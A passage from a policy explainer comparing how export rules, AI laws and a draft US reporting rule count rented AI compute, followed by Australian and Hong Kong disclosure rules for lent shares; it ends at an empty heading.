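A tenant would still have had to report any training run of more than 10^26 operations, because the draft's other trigger applied regardless of who owned the chips. A developer training a single model on a rented cluster at the draft's cluster threshold would have reached that figure in about a month. BIS might then have learned how much hardware the developer rented by asking follow-up questions. Based on the January survey, WSGR expected BIS to ask developers about their "computing hardware capacity for model development", which could well include rented hardware.

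Tenants would have escaped reporting if none of their training runs was enormous. A company could have rented 200,000 chips to run finished models for its customers, or to carry out hundreds of smaller experiments, and reported nothing. The company it rented from would have reported the cluster under its own name.

### The objection that compute is a poor measure of risk

The Center for Data Innovation, part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, supported gathering information about the AI industry but opposed the way BIS proposed to select companies. Its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* argues that computing power is a poor guide to danger, because a model trained with enormous compute may be harmless and a cleverly designed one trained with much less may be more capable and more dangerous. The Center wanted thresholds based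 on performance and revised as models change. It pointed out that the AI Safety Institute, also within Commerce, had already drafted guidelines that assess risk by capability.

Pistillo and colleagues give the usual reply, that a compute threshold is only a first filter. A threshold also has the advantage that it can be applied before training, when a developer can estimate the size of the run but can't yet test the model. The first-filter reply works well against the complaint about harmless large models, because a developer flagged unnecessarily only has to fill out a questionnaire. It is weaker against the complaint about dangerous small models, because officials have no reason to look again at models the filter lets through. BIS itself noted that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use".

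The objection is much weaker against the cluster clause. A cluster can't be tested on biology questions or hacking tasks, and its capacity is what the government wanted to know, particularly if the aim was to survey the country's industrial strength. The Center's comments are nearly all about models, and under its proposed alternative the government would not learn who had 100,000 chips.

The Center did notice that "possession" could be a difficult word, but in a different case: the draft's question about who owned and possessed a model's weights. The Center pointed out that the answer is often unclear for open-source models, which many people may build together and anyone may copy. It feared that tracking and reporting this information would burden informal groups of contributors, who were not equipped to do it.

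### After the revocation

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. That cancelled the instruction to collect reports on clusters and removed one of the authorities BIS had cited for the September draft. The main authority was the Defense Production Act, a statute that a president cannot revoke. The rules on foreign cloud customers also had partial support from an order Trump had signed in January 2021, which told Commerce to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities.

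*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists the September draft as proposed but not enacted. AGORA's copy dates from November 2024, so the entry might not reflect a later withdrawal. Either way, the draft requires nothing of a company with a cluster, because a proposed rule isn't binding until an agency issues it in final form.

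### Laws that ask about models

Most AI laws passed since 2023 regulate models or their developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 training operations, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training ends. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 is also directed at model developers.

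The European, Californian and New York laws avoid the tenant problem because a developer that trains on rented chips has the same duties as one that owns them, and a cloud company that only rents out chips has none. But the laws do not require a developer to report the total capacity it can use, and a company that has assembled 200,000 chips and hasn't yet trained anything large does not have to disclose anything under them.

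The AI Act lets officials estimate the minimum computing capacity a developer had. The developer's technical documentation has to cover the computing resources used in training, such as the number of operations, and the training time. If a model took 10^26 operations over 90 days, the chips averaged about 1.3 × 10^19 operations a second. That takes roughly 32,500 H100s running at 40% of peak speed. The developer might have had ten times as many, with the rest doing other work.

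In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required operators of large clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a model covered by the bill. It used the executive order's thresholds for a large cluster, 100 gigabits and 10^20 operations a second. Operators would have kept most of the information themselves, as they do under other know-your-customer (KYC) rules. SB 53 has no equivalent requirement.

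The European rule closest to a capacity-reporting requirement is an energy rule. Since 2024, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment have had to file annual figures with a European database. That threshold is equivalent to about 344 H100s, at the 1,453 watts per chip that Epoch AI assumes for computing equipment, and is far lower than in any of the American proposals. The figures cover power, energy, water and server capacity, but the server capacity measure was designed for general-purpose servers and does not translate into AI capacity. Operators also do not have to name the customers who use their data centres.

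### Malaysia's plan

Malaysia is drafting a reporting requirement for data-centre operators. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that the government wanted to know who operates each data centre, where it is and how many GPUs it brings into the country. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes these as disclosures by companies applying to build data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* reports a broader plan, in which operators would also disclose their electricity use and the identities of their hyperscale customers, and the government would monitor each data centre throughout its life. The authorities had approved 117 data-centre projects by the time of the announcement.

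The purpose is narrower than early warning about powerful AI. Washington has been pressing Malaysia to stop restricted American chips from reaching China, and Johari acknowledged that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported GPUs legally and then shipped them abroad. Existing law mainly covers the movement of chips. *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that Malaysia added requirements in July 2025 for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance American AI chips. Those requirements do little about chips that stay in Malaysia but are used from another country.

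This limit came up when Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed, faced allegations that it might have been used to channel Nvidia chips to Chinese users. Johari said on 12 November that he could not see what law the government would use to investigate a company that bought GPUs for its own data centres. Megaspeed said it took its obligations under American export law extremely seriously. Later that month Johari said that agencies were still verifying matters at Speedmatrix, and referred questions about a police investigation to the home minister.

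By then he had also narrowed the plan. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* quotes his written reply that the duty "will only apply to GPUs that are subject to US export controls". A data centre could therefore hold any number of chips below the American limits without declaring them, and the scope would change whenever Washington revised its list. That makes sense for a government trying to prevent smuggling, but it would be a poor basis for measuring how much AI capacity Malaysia has, or how much any one company could bring together.

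Johari has not specified whether operators would have to disclose chip models and serial numbers. Without knowing the chip models, officials could not convert a count of GPUs into computing capacity. It is also unclear who would declare chips that a colocation tenant imports and installs itself. If the duty covers only what the data centre's operator imports, it would miss the arrangement that Johari said smugglers had used.

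The Digital Ministry expects to put its Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it. The American export rule of November 2026 gives data centres serving Chinese companies until about mid-February to obtain licences, so Malaysian operators may well have to identify their customers before Malaysian law requires it. In late November the trade ministry still had no details from operators about customers based in China, though Johari said it was gathering customer information and would continue to under the new requirements.

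Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Star that this was understandable, because operators had never had to disclose such information and most had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. He thought the immediate priority was a secure and confidential way for them to report. He also noted that colocation operators supply the building and may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips inside it. A law that asks them for the user's name will achieve little unless their tenants have to tell them.

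## How does the American rule of November 2026 count rented compute?

An American export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires suppliers to find out who uses the chips in foreign data centres. It is a licensing rule with some reporting duties, so a company that makes none of the transactions it covers has nothing to file, however many chips it holds. But its threshold depends on how much computing power a customer can access, whoever owns the hardware, so the rule is a working example of how to count rented compute.

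BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an "interim final rule", so it took effect at once and BIS is collecting comments afterwards. Chinese companies could no longer buy the most advanced American chips, so some rented them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of AI chips in those years, far out of proportion to their economies. Under a recent executive order, American agencies now write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence", so the rule's "advanced SI items" are AI chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology.

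### The test in section 744.24

Under the new section 744.24 of the export regulations, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP "to or for" certain companies. These companies are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) puts the number of countries at 22, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

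Twelve million TPP is about 758 H100s or 300 of Nvidia's newer GB200s, which would fill a little over four of the 72-chip racks Nvidia sells. That is tiny by frontier standards, although BIS calls it a "significant volume" of computing power. Running at 40% of peak speed, 758 H100s would need more than a year to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 training operations.

The threshold is based on capacity, and the test as National Law Review describes it has no minimum rental period. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 H100s for a weekend therefore exceeds the threshold, while one that rents 700 for five years does not, even though the second company gets over 600 times as many chip-days.

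Whether a company counts as restricted depends more on where it or its parent is headquartered than on where it operates. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary is restricted because of its parent, but an American company's Shanghai office does not become restricted by logging in from China. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close American ally.

The rule probably doesn't cover chips rented in the United States. Although BIS writes "wherever located", the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, and the rule's summary refers to "overseas data centers". If a Chinese company's subsidiary rented 10,000 chips in Texas, nobody would have exported anything. An American developer renting from an American cloud company falls outside the test wherever the chips are, so officials would learn nothing from the rule about Anthropic's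 use of Colossus 1.

### One customer, two sites

Suppose the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company rents 500 H100s at each of two data centres in Japan. Each set of chips totals 7.9 million TPP, so the two sets total 15.8 million. Whether anyone needs a licence depends on how the sites are connected.

| Arrangement | Amount to compare with 12 million TPP | Licence? |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, two linked sites | 15.8 million | Yes |
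| One provider, two unlinked sites | 7.9 million at each | Apparently not |
| Two unrelated providers, unlinked sites | 7.9 million at each | Apparently not |
| Two unrelated providers, sites networked by the customer | 7.9 or 15.8 million | Unsettled |

The customer has the same 1,000 chips in every row. The rule adds up computing power across linked data centres, but it does not appear to require anyone to add up everything a customer rents around the world. If a customer rents from two unrelated providers, neither would necessarily know about the other.

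The definition of "linked" therefore matters, and lawyers paraphrase it differently. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads *and* replicate data as a unified whole. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses *or* instead of *and*. Cloud companies routinely copy customers' data between sites as a backup. That might be enough to link two sites under Katten's wording, although "as a unified whole" suggests a closer connection. Under Morrison Foerster's wording, the sites would also have to share resources and balance workloads.

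Developers can spread a training run over chips in several places, so a customer could in principle link two providers' data centres and use them as one. Each provider would think it was running an ordinary, separate data centre. Even if BIS treated such sites as linked, the providers would need a licence only if they knew about the arrangement.

Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest. An operator could go further and split a restricted customer's 1,000 chips between two unconnected buildings. That would hamper training, because the chips could no longer work together on one model. It would matter much less to a customer running finished models, since each building could run its own copies. BIS is worried about both uses, but counting only linked sites is much better suited to addressing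 training.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each restricted company or to all of them together. Two unrelated Chinese companies that each rent 400 H100s in the same building would have 6.3 million TPP each and 12.7 million together. BIS refers in one place to computing power provided to "an entity" and elsewhere to "companies", and the law firms' summaries are similarly divided. The operator in this example appears to need a licence only under the plural wording.

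Two subsidiaries of one Chinese parent are both restricted because of where the parent is headquartered, but that doesn't settle whether to add their chips together. Presumably BIS would, because otherwise a company could get around the rule by setting up a second subsidiary. Morrison Foerster names the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues on which companies should consider commenting.

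### Customers behind customers

BIS's test covers "direct or indirect" access, including access through an intermediary. If a Japanese data centre rents 2,000 H100s to a Korean reseller, which rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese video company, the Chinese company has access to 15.8 million TPP. The data centre's chip supplier would need a licence if it knew about the arrangement, even though the data centre's contract is only with the reseller.

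The word "for" may extend the rule further. Katten reads it as covering customers that train or provide models for restricted companies. Under that reading, if a developer in Seoul trained a model for a Chinese carmaker on 1,000 rented H100s, the carmaker would count as the beneficiary of all 1,000, even if it never logged in.

The rule is harder to apply when a developer provides a model to many customers at once. Suppose the same developer runs one model on 5,000 H100s, and Chinese companies send a tenth of the requests. A tenth of the chips is 500, which is below the threshold, but all 5,000 are available to answer any one request. BIS would need a way to apportion shared chips to decide whether that service requires a licence. A notice regime would have the same problem if it counted a model's output as a holding.

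Suppliers must check more of a customer's ownership than the licence test considers. BIS requires diligence on "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in the listed countries, while the need for a licence depends on the customer's headquarters and ultimate parent. A supplier's records should therefore include a Singapore company's 20% Chinese shareholder, but that stake alone wouldn't make the company restricted.

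The threshold is based on the customer's access, but the exporter, the owner or operator of the data centre, or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain the licence. The customer does not have to file anything to rent the chips.

### Did an older control already cover renting?

BIS says that some of this renting was already illegal. In October 2023 it restricted exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or another listed country. BIS now says that this wording included delivering the chips' computing power as a service. National Law Review points out that the wording didn't expressly include this, and many companies assumed that it wasn't covered.

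BIS reads that older control as covering a remote user of more than 50% of a data centre's compute, whereas the new threshold depends on how much computing power the user can get. A customer with 600 H100s in a building of 1,000 has more than half the compute but is below the new threshold of 12 million TPP. A customer with 40,000 in a building of 100,000 has less than half but exceeds the new threshold more than 50 times over. The older test is perhaps based on the theory that a site dominated by one tenant exists for that tenant's benefit.

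In guidance of 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) had already told exporters that the control on chips for companies from the listed countries still applied and that they should keep seeking licences. It also told bona fide data centre operators that they didn't have to stop ongoing use.

But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) recounts that BIS had earlier told companies that selling computing capacity was not subject to the export regulations, because the provider doesn't ship the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, apparently because it believed it needed new powers to regulate remote access. WilmerHale says that with the new rule, BIS appears to claim broader authority under the existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

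BIS's position is strongest for future shipments, because it can restrict an export based on what the recipient will do with the goods, and renting them to a Chinese company is one such use. For chips already abroad, the agency relies on a long-standing provision of the export regulations that treats a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer, even if nothing moves. Its claim about past rentals is much weaker, since companies could reasonably have relied on the published advice. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

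The new rule also repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued under the Biden administration in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. That rule would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, treating countries differently by tier, and would have controlled exports of some models' weights. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. The repeal removes the tiers, the control on weights and a special authorisation for approved data centres.

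BIS kept a provision that extends American jurisdiction to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, even after a manufacturer builds them into foreign servers. Without it, the remote-access test would miss many of the leading chips, because factories in Taiwan make most of them.

### Reports, records and licences

The rule generates several kinds of information, but only some of it goes to BIS.

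| Duty | Who has it | Where the information goes |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly shipment report | Suppliers to American-headquartered companies in five countries | BIS |
| Records of customer checks | Suppliers to foreign data centres | The supplier's files |
| Warning about later changes of use | Suppliers making shipments without a licence | The recipient |
| Filing for a recommender system | Whoever relies on that exclusion | BIS |
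| Licence application when customers change | The data centre's owner or operator, or another party making the transfer | BIS |

The monthly reports come closest to giving notice of capacity. In addition to the remote-access test, BIS now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where it considers chips more likely than in most places to be diverted to China. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

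Recipients with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided that the supplier reports the shipment under a new section 743.10. National Law Review lists what the report must include:

- the parties to the transaction and their ultimate parents
- the final destination and any additional end users
- the product's name, stock number and export classification
- its total processing performance (TPP)
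- the quantity and the date

The report is due on the first business day of the following month, so suppliers had to report shipments from the last twelve days of November by 1 December. If an American cloud company took 10,000 GB200s into Malaysia, BIS would learn within weeks of about 400 million TPP and the names of the company and its parent.

Officials could add these reports together to estimate how much capacity American companies have brought into the five countries, but the total would omit everything installed before 19 November 2026. They would also have no routine way to subtract retired chips, because each report covers a transaction rather than a continuing holding. If the cloud company later rented the 10,000 chips to an American AI developer, the monthly duty would not require either company to tell BIS.

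The records of customer checks contain the names that a notice regime would collect, but BIS would see them only if it asked. An exporter needs these records to show that it doesn't know of a restricted use. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, National Law Review says this is a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead. Katten goes further and says the exporter is presumed to know of a prohibited use. In either case, an exporter that ships anyway takes a serious legal risk, which gives the data centre a commercial reason to answer. A Malaysian operator that has promised its tenants confidentiality may have to renegotiate those contracts or go without new chips.

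The duty continues as the data centre's customers change, so checks made at delivery aren't enough. Suppose a Japanese company gives up 1,000 H100s at the end of its lease and a Chinese company rents them next. The chips stay in their racks, but the data centre now needs a licence. It could presumably also need one if a Chinese group bought the Japanese company halfway through the lease. Operators therefore need to keep track of who owns their customers.

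### Recommender systems and the United Arab Emirates

BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because it says they don't pose the same threat to national security. National Law Review and Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney explain that anyone relying on the exemption must file with BIS, although the agency's summary describes the exemption as if it were automatic. BIS has published separate instructions for exclusion filings.

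National Law Review says that for the exemption to apply, a customer must use its computing access *exclusively* for a qualifying system, while Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney describe the systems as ones used *primarily* to filter and suggest products, services or content. These statements may be compatible, since the first is about the access and the second is about the software. But a customer that ran recommendations by day and trained a language model by night would clearly fail National Law Review's test. It would also be hard to catch, because the chips and the building would look the same at both times.

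The United Arab Emirates is not among the five countries that BIS lists, but Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the rule imposes a new licence requirement there too, with an exception for transactions involving only certain preapproved entities. This is probably because the rule, according to Morrison Foerster, restores older licence requirements for several groups of countries as well as adding the five, and the Emirates have long belonged to one of those groups. If so, the firms disagree mainly about whether to call the requirement new, but an exporter who read only the list of five could still miss it.

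### Deadlines and responses

Companies have 60 days from publication to comment on the rule. The sixtieth day is 18 January 2027, which Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) gives as the deadline. Morrison Foerster and National Law Review give 19 January, probably because the 18th is Martin Luther King Day, a federal holiday. Shipments already in transit when the rule took effect could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days.

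Data centres that were already providing restricted customers with more than the threshold amount have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Those that don't will "face future export restrictions". This threat is much less effective against operators that are satisfied with the chips they have than against those that need new ones every year.

If an operator in this position applies for a licence, it has to tell BIS about a service that the agency may consider to have been illegal since 2023. If it doesn't apply, it has to drop the customer or risk losing its supply of chips. BIS would learn more about existing rentals if it promised not to punish operators that came forward, but it would then have to overlook some past violations.

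In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale takes as a sign that agencies were split over whether to issue it. Morrison Foerster expects the rule to have major effects on many industries and suggests that data-centre operators, cloud providers and chip companies consider raising their concerns, directly or through trade associations. Some of the disruption comes from tighter controls on who may design advanced chips for manufacture abroad, which have little to do with renting. Holland & Knight warn that designers headquartered in Israel will feel the effects immediately unless BIS has already approved them.

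Governments have reason to cooperate. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and it may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the American export-control system.

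## Why must both the lender and the borrower of a share report it?

The American export rule counts a chip towards whoever can use it, regardless of who owns it. Australian securities law, by contrast, counts lent shares towards both the lender and the borrower. The borrower can vote or sell the shares, and the lender can demand them back within days, so each counts the whole parcel and reports it if it is big enough. The same shares can therefore appear in three or four investors' notices at once, which regulators in Australia and Hong Kong have largely accepted.

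### Why large shareholders give notice

Notice rules exist to prevent control of a listed company from changing hands on the stock exchange without most of its shareholders knowing. An investor who secretly bought 19% would be well placed to take the company over, and the sellers might have held out for a higher price had they known.

The main guide to the Australian rules is *Substantial holding disclosure and tracing requirements* (2026), usually called RG 222, from the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which enforces them. ASIC wants the market to know who controls large blocks of votes, who their associates are, and which agreements affect the sale of the shares or how their holders vote. Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) has a similar aim. According to the SFC's *Securities and Futures Ordinance Part XV*, investors should be able to identify both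 the people who control shares and those "in a position to control" them, which can include someone who has lent shares and can get them back.

In Australia, a holder must notify the company and the exchange on reaching 5% of the votes, on falling below 5%, and, in between, whenever the holding changes by enough, traditionally one percentage point. The notice is due within two business days after the holder knew, or should have known, of the change. During a takeover bid, every substantial holder must give notice by 9.30 am on the next trading day. Holders can't report just the net result of several changes. An investor who buys 6% on Monday and sells it on Tuesday must disclose both the purchase and the sale, even though the holding is gone before the first notice is due.

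Other markets set different thresholds and deadlines. Charltons' *The Securities and Futures Ordinance* explains that Hong Kong lowered its threshold from 10% to 5%, and that holders must then file a new notice when their percentage, rounded down to a whole number, changes. A rise from 5.9% to 6.1% therefore needs a notice, but a rise from 6.1% to 6.9% doesn't. The Hong Kong ordinance, in force since 2003, gave holders three business days to report. Britain has traditionally set a lower threshold of 3% and allowed two trading days for shares in British companies. In the United States, amendments adopted in 2023 cut the deadline for an investor who passes 5% from ten days to five business days, though many institutions that didn't aim to influence control could wait until 45 days after the end of the quarter.

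ASIC lists the British, American and New Zealand rules, but not Hong Kong's, as equivalent to its own. If a company under one of the equivalent regimes is also listed in Australia and promptly passes the foreign notices to the Australian exchange, its shareholders don't have to report under the Australian rules as well.

### How a share loan works

A share loan is a sale in which the borrower promises to return the same number of shares later. Suppose a pension fund lends shares worth $100 million to a broker on standard terms.

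1. The two agree on the number of shares and the fee, usually under a standard master contract that they signed earlier.
2. The broker gives the fund collateral, in cash or other securities, in case it fails to return the shares. If the collateral is cash, the fund usually pays interest on it.
3. The fund transfers the shares. The broker now has full title and can keep them, sell them or lend them to somebody else.
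4. If the company pays a dividend, the broker pays the fund an equal amount.
5. Either side can end the loan at any time. The broker then has to deliver the same shares or equivalent ones within one normal settlement cycle, the few days that the market allows for completing a trade.

Many borrowers want the shares for short selling, which means selling them at once and hoping to buy replacements more cheaply before the loan ends. Others need shares to complete a trade that would otherwise fail, or to take advantage of a dividend. Some borrow for reasons connected with voting.

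The standard Australian share-lending contract requires a borrower that still has the shares to do its best to have them voted as the lender wishes. But ASIC understands that the parties often delete this clause. Without it, a lender that wants to influence a vote has to recall its shares in time for the meeting.

### Two interests in one share

Australian law attributes a share to everyone who has a "relevant interest" in it, which broadly means holding it or having power over its vote or its sale. The borrower gets a relevant interest as soon as it is legally committed to borrowing particular shares, which may be days before they arrive. Signing a master contract usually isn't enough, because it doesn't commit anyone to lend anything.

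The lender keeps a relevant interest in the shares because it has the right to recall them. For reporting purposes, section 608(8) of the Corporations Act treats a right to obtain shares in future as power over them now.

Financial firms disputed both points when ASIC consulted on the rules in 2009 and 2010. ASIC's *Response to submissions on CP 107 Securities lending and substantial holding disclosure* (2011) records the argument that a borrower has no power over the shares until they arrive, because the standard contract lets it claim damages for non-delivery but doesn't let it ask a court to order delivery. ASIC rejected this. Other firms said the lender had sold the shares and so shouldn't count them, and they cited a 2008 Australian judgment on the legal effect of share loans. They pointed out that the lender can't vote or sell the shares during the loan.

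A lender can't vote shares while they are on loan, but it can usually recall them in time for a shareholder meeting, because companies call meetings weeks ahead and a recall takes days. If lenders didn't have to report lent shares, an investor could also hide its stake by lending it to a friendly broker just before launching a bid.

Borrowing raises a separate worry, which one respondent called vote buying. An investor can borrow shares to vote them at a meeting without taking on the usual risk of owning them. It can also borrow shares and not vote them, which takes votes away from the other side. The respondent gave no examples, so the danger was largely theoretical, at least in Australia.

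Both parties may have an interest in the collateral too. If the broker in the example gave the fund a 5% stake in another company as collateral, the fund would probably have to report that stake, even though it never set out to invest in that company. The broker would also keep counting the stake if it could swap it for other collateral. Respondents said that lenders weren't counting collateral at the time and wanted ASIC to treat it like the security for any other financial advance, but ASIC kept to its view.

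### How an 8% block produces 19.5% of notices

Suppose a fund owns 8% of a company and has already reported it. The fund lends 6% to a broker, and the broker lends 5.5% on to a hedge fund. None of them has any other shares in the company.

| Party | Has title to | Can recall | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Broker | 0.5% | 5.5% | 6% |
| Hedge fund | 5.5% | Nothing | 5.5% |
| Total | 8% | 11.5% | 19.5% |

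The fund files nothing when it makes the loan, because its interest stays at 8%. The broker must report 6% within two business days of its firm commitment, and the hedge fund must report 5.5% within two business days of its own. If the broker lends the shares out the same day, it has to describe its interest as a lender's right to recall them. If it waits a week, it will already have reported itself as a holder with a duty to return the shares, and ASIC doesn't ask it to file again.

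Each of the three figures is correct. The fund can get 8% of the votes by recalling its loan. The broker can get 6% by recalling its own loan to the hedge fund, until the fund recalls its shares from the broker. The hedge fund can vote 5.5% tomorrow. But only one of them can vote a given share at a time, so adding the figures counts some shares more than once.

A careful reader can work this out from the notices. The broker has to summarise its loan agreements, naming the parties and stating who has the voting rights and whether the lender can recall the shares early. The hedge fund has to do the same, so each notice names the other party to the loan. This method fails when a holding is too small to report. If the hedge fund had borrowed 4.9%, it would have filed nothing, and outsiders might not have learned where those shares had gone.

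If the hedge fund then short-sells its 5.5% to a single buyer, the buyer gains an interest at the time of the trade. In ASIC's worked examples, a seller keeps its own interest until the shares are delivered, so for a few days four parties have interests that add up to 25%. Once the trade settles, the hedge fund reports that it has ceased to be a substantial holder, and the total returns to 19.5%. If it had sold to thousands of small investors instead, none of them would have reported anything, and the total would have fallen to 14%.

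### What the industry objected to

Money Management's *More transparency on securities lending* reported that ASIC began the consultation because it was concerned that investors were acquiring large stakes through loans without enough transparency. ASIC acknowledged from the start that disclosure would have costs. Most of the 14 submissions came from firms involved in share lending, many of which wanted a broad exemption.

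Their most obvious complaint was that several notices about one parcel of shares added noise and could mislead the market about who had the votes. The parties often can't file one joint notice instead, because their interests in the shares differ. ASIC replied that the law allows several people to report the same parcel, and that the detail in a complete notice reduces the noise.

That answer helps a reader who opens the notices and compares them, but it is much less help to someone who sees only a headline percentage. The submissions described financial journalists who had tried to interpret changes in prime brokers' holdings as signs of a battle for control, when the brokers' clients had merely moved shares in or out of their accounts.

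A hedge fund that borrows 5.5% of a company's shares to sell them short is betting that the price will fall, but it has to announce a substantial holding, which looks like confidence in the company. ASIC's main safeguard is to require a proper description of the interest. The borrower can't just write "direct interest" and has to report that it is obliged to return the shares. It still has to report the holding even though it has already sold the shares.

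The firms also complained about cost. Each standard contract ran to at least 40 pages, and holders were supposed to attach every one that contributed to their stake. Brokers arranged many loans by telephone or through messages that were hard to retrieve. Some respondents warned that lenders would withdraw from the market, making shares harder to borrow and trading more expensive. These were predictions by interested parties, and ASIC's report contains no measurements to support them. ASIC agreed that attaching the contracts was pointless, and now accepts a short summary if the holder supplies the full documents to ASIC or the company on request.

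One group of respondents proposed that only the ultimate lender and the ultimate borrower should report, with intermediaries counting only the shares they still have. In the example, the fund would report 8% and the hedge fund 5.5%. The broker, left with 0.5%, would report nothing, so the total would fall to 13.5%. Counting shares only by title would bring the total down to the true 8%, but then only the hedge fund would have to report. The company would get no report from the fund, which could have 8% of the votes within days.

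ASIC considered a narrower exemption for brokers that borrow shares and lend them on within the same trading day. The industry said this didn't go far enough, since a broker may build up borrowed shares over several days before lending them on. Firms also said the cost of changing their computer systems would outweigh the benefit. ASIC dropped the idea, so the reporting rules still cover brokers that act as middlemen.

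### What a holder in Australia may leave out

ASIC modified the rules where strict compliance produced impractical or unhelpful notices. It made most of these changes in 2011. ASIC (2021) remade them and added relief for intermediaries that arrange loans for clients.

The lender can ignore what the borrower does next. Without this relief, the lending fund's interest would depend on the borrower keeping an interest of its own. When the hedge fund sold its 5.5%, the lending fund would technically drop from 8% to 2.5%, and the broker from 6% to 0.5%. If it knew about the sale, each would have to report that it was no longer a substantial holder. When the hedge fund later bought replacement shares and returned them, both would have to report again.

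A lender rarely knows what has happened to its shares, so ASIC lets it assume that nothing has changed, even if it knows the borrower has sold them. The lender's reported figure then includes shares that now belong to somebody else, although it can still demand the same number back. ASIC preferred a stable figure based on the right of recall to one that changed whenever someone else traded the shares.

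Prime brokers posed a different problem. These are investment banks that hold shares for hedge funds and other professional clients, finance their trades and lend them securities. Their contracts commonly let them borrow anything in a client's account without asking. That right alone gives a prime broker a relevant interest in every share in the account from the day the arrangement begins. A client can give this right to more than one prime broker. If a fund with an 8% stake gave it to two, the three parties would report a combined 24%, even if neither broker had borrowed any shares.

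Under the relief, a prime broker counts the shares only when it uses its right to borrow them. Firms told ASIC that prime brokers typically borrowed not much more than a tenth of their clients' shares, and might borrow none in over three-quarters of the companies. The firms expected the change to cut prime brokers' notices by 50% to 75%. ASIC's own reason is that the broker gains more substantive control when it takes the shares, so that is the better time to report.

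The relief applies only if the client remains free to deal in the shares and the broker acquired the right in the ordinary course of business. A bank that was accumulating rights over one company's shares for a corporate client would not qualify. The relief continues during a takeover contest, even though an unused right to borrow 8% of the target could then matter a good deal. ASIC notes that the broker may disclose the right voluntarily, to avoid any suggestion that its silence had made the contest unfair.

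Agent lenders arrange loans for clients without borrowing the shares themselves. Many are custodians, the institutions that keep shares safe for investors. They can usually end a loan without asking the client, which is enough to give them a relevant interest. Before the relief, an agent had to count all the shares a client made available on signing the contract, but had nothing new to report when it lent them. Now it counts shares only once it has lent them. If an agent had arranged the fund's 6% loan, it would report 6%, and the total in the example would rise to 25.5%.

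Only five organisations responded to the consultation on agents, and they disagreed. The Australian Shareholders Association opposed the relief, partly because investors have an interest in knowing that somebody might lend the shares out. The industry wanted agents exempted altogether. ASIC refused because it doesn't generally exempt people who have active discretion over shares. In 2026, the Australian Financial Markets Association (AFMA), a trade body, supported extending the reliefs for five years but again asked ASIC to remove agents from the rules entirely.

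The last relief ASIC gives lets holders leave the fee for a share loan out of their notices. Notices normally have to state what the holder paid or received for its interest, because the price of a large stake can show how much a buyer values control. A loan fee instead mostly reflects the borrower's credit, the collateral and the wider business relationship, and firms often bundle it with other charges. One respondent argued that an unusual fee can reveal an unusual loan, such as one that a company director is using to raise money. That seems a fair point, but it would apply to few loans, and ASIC decided that disclosing the fee generally wouldn't make the market better informed.

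These reliefs apply only to notices. Australian law also generally bars anyone from going above 20% of a listed company's votes except by permitted routes such as a takeover bid. Borrowed shares still count towards that limit, so a broker that borrowed 6% from each of four funds would reach 24%, even if it had already lent every share to somebody else.

### Hong Kong's lending pool

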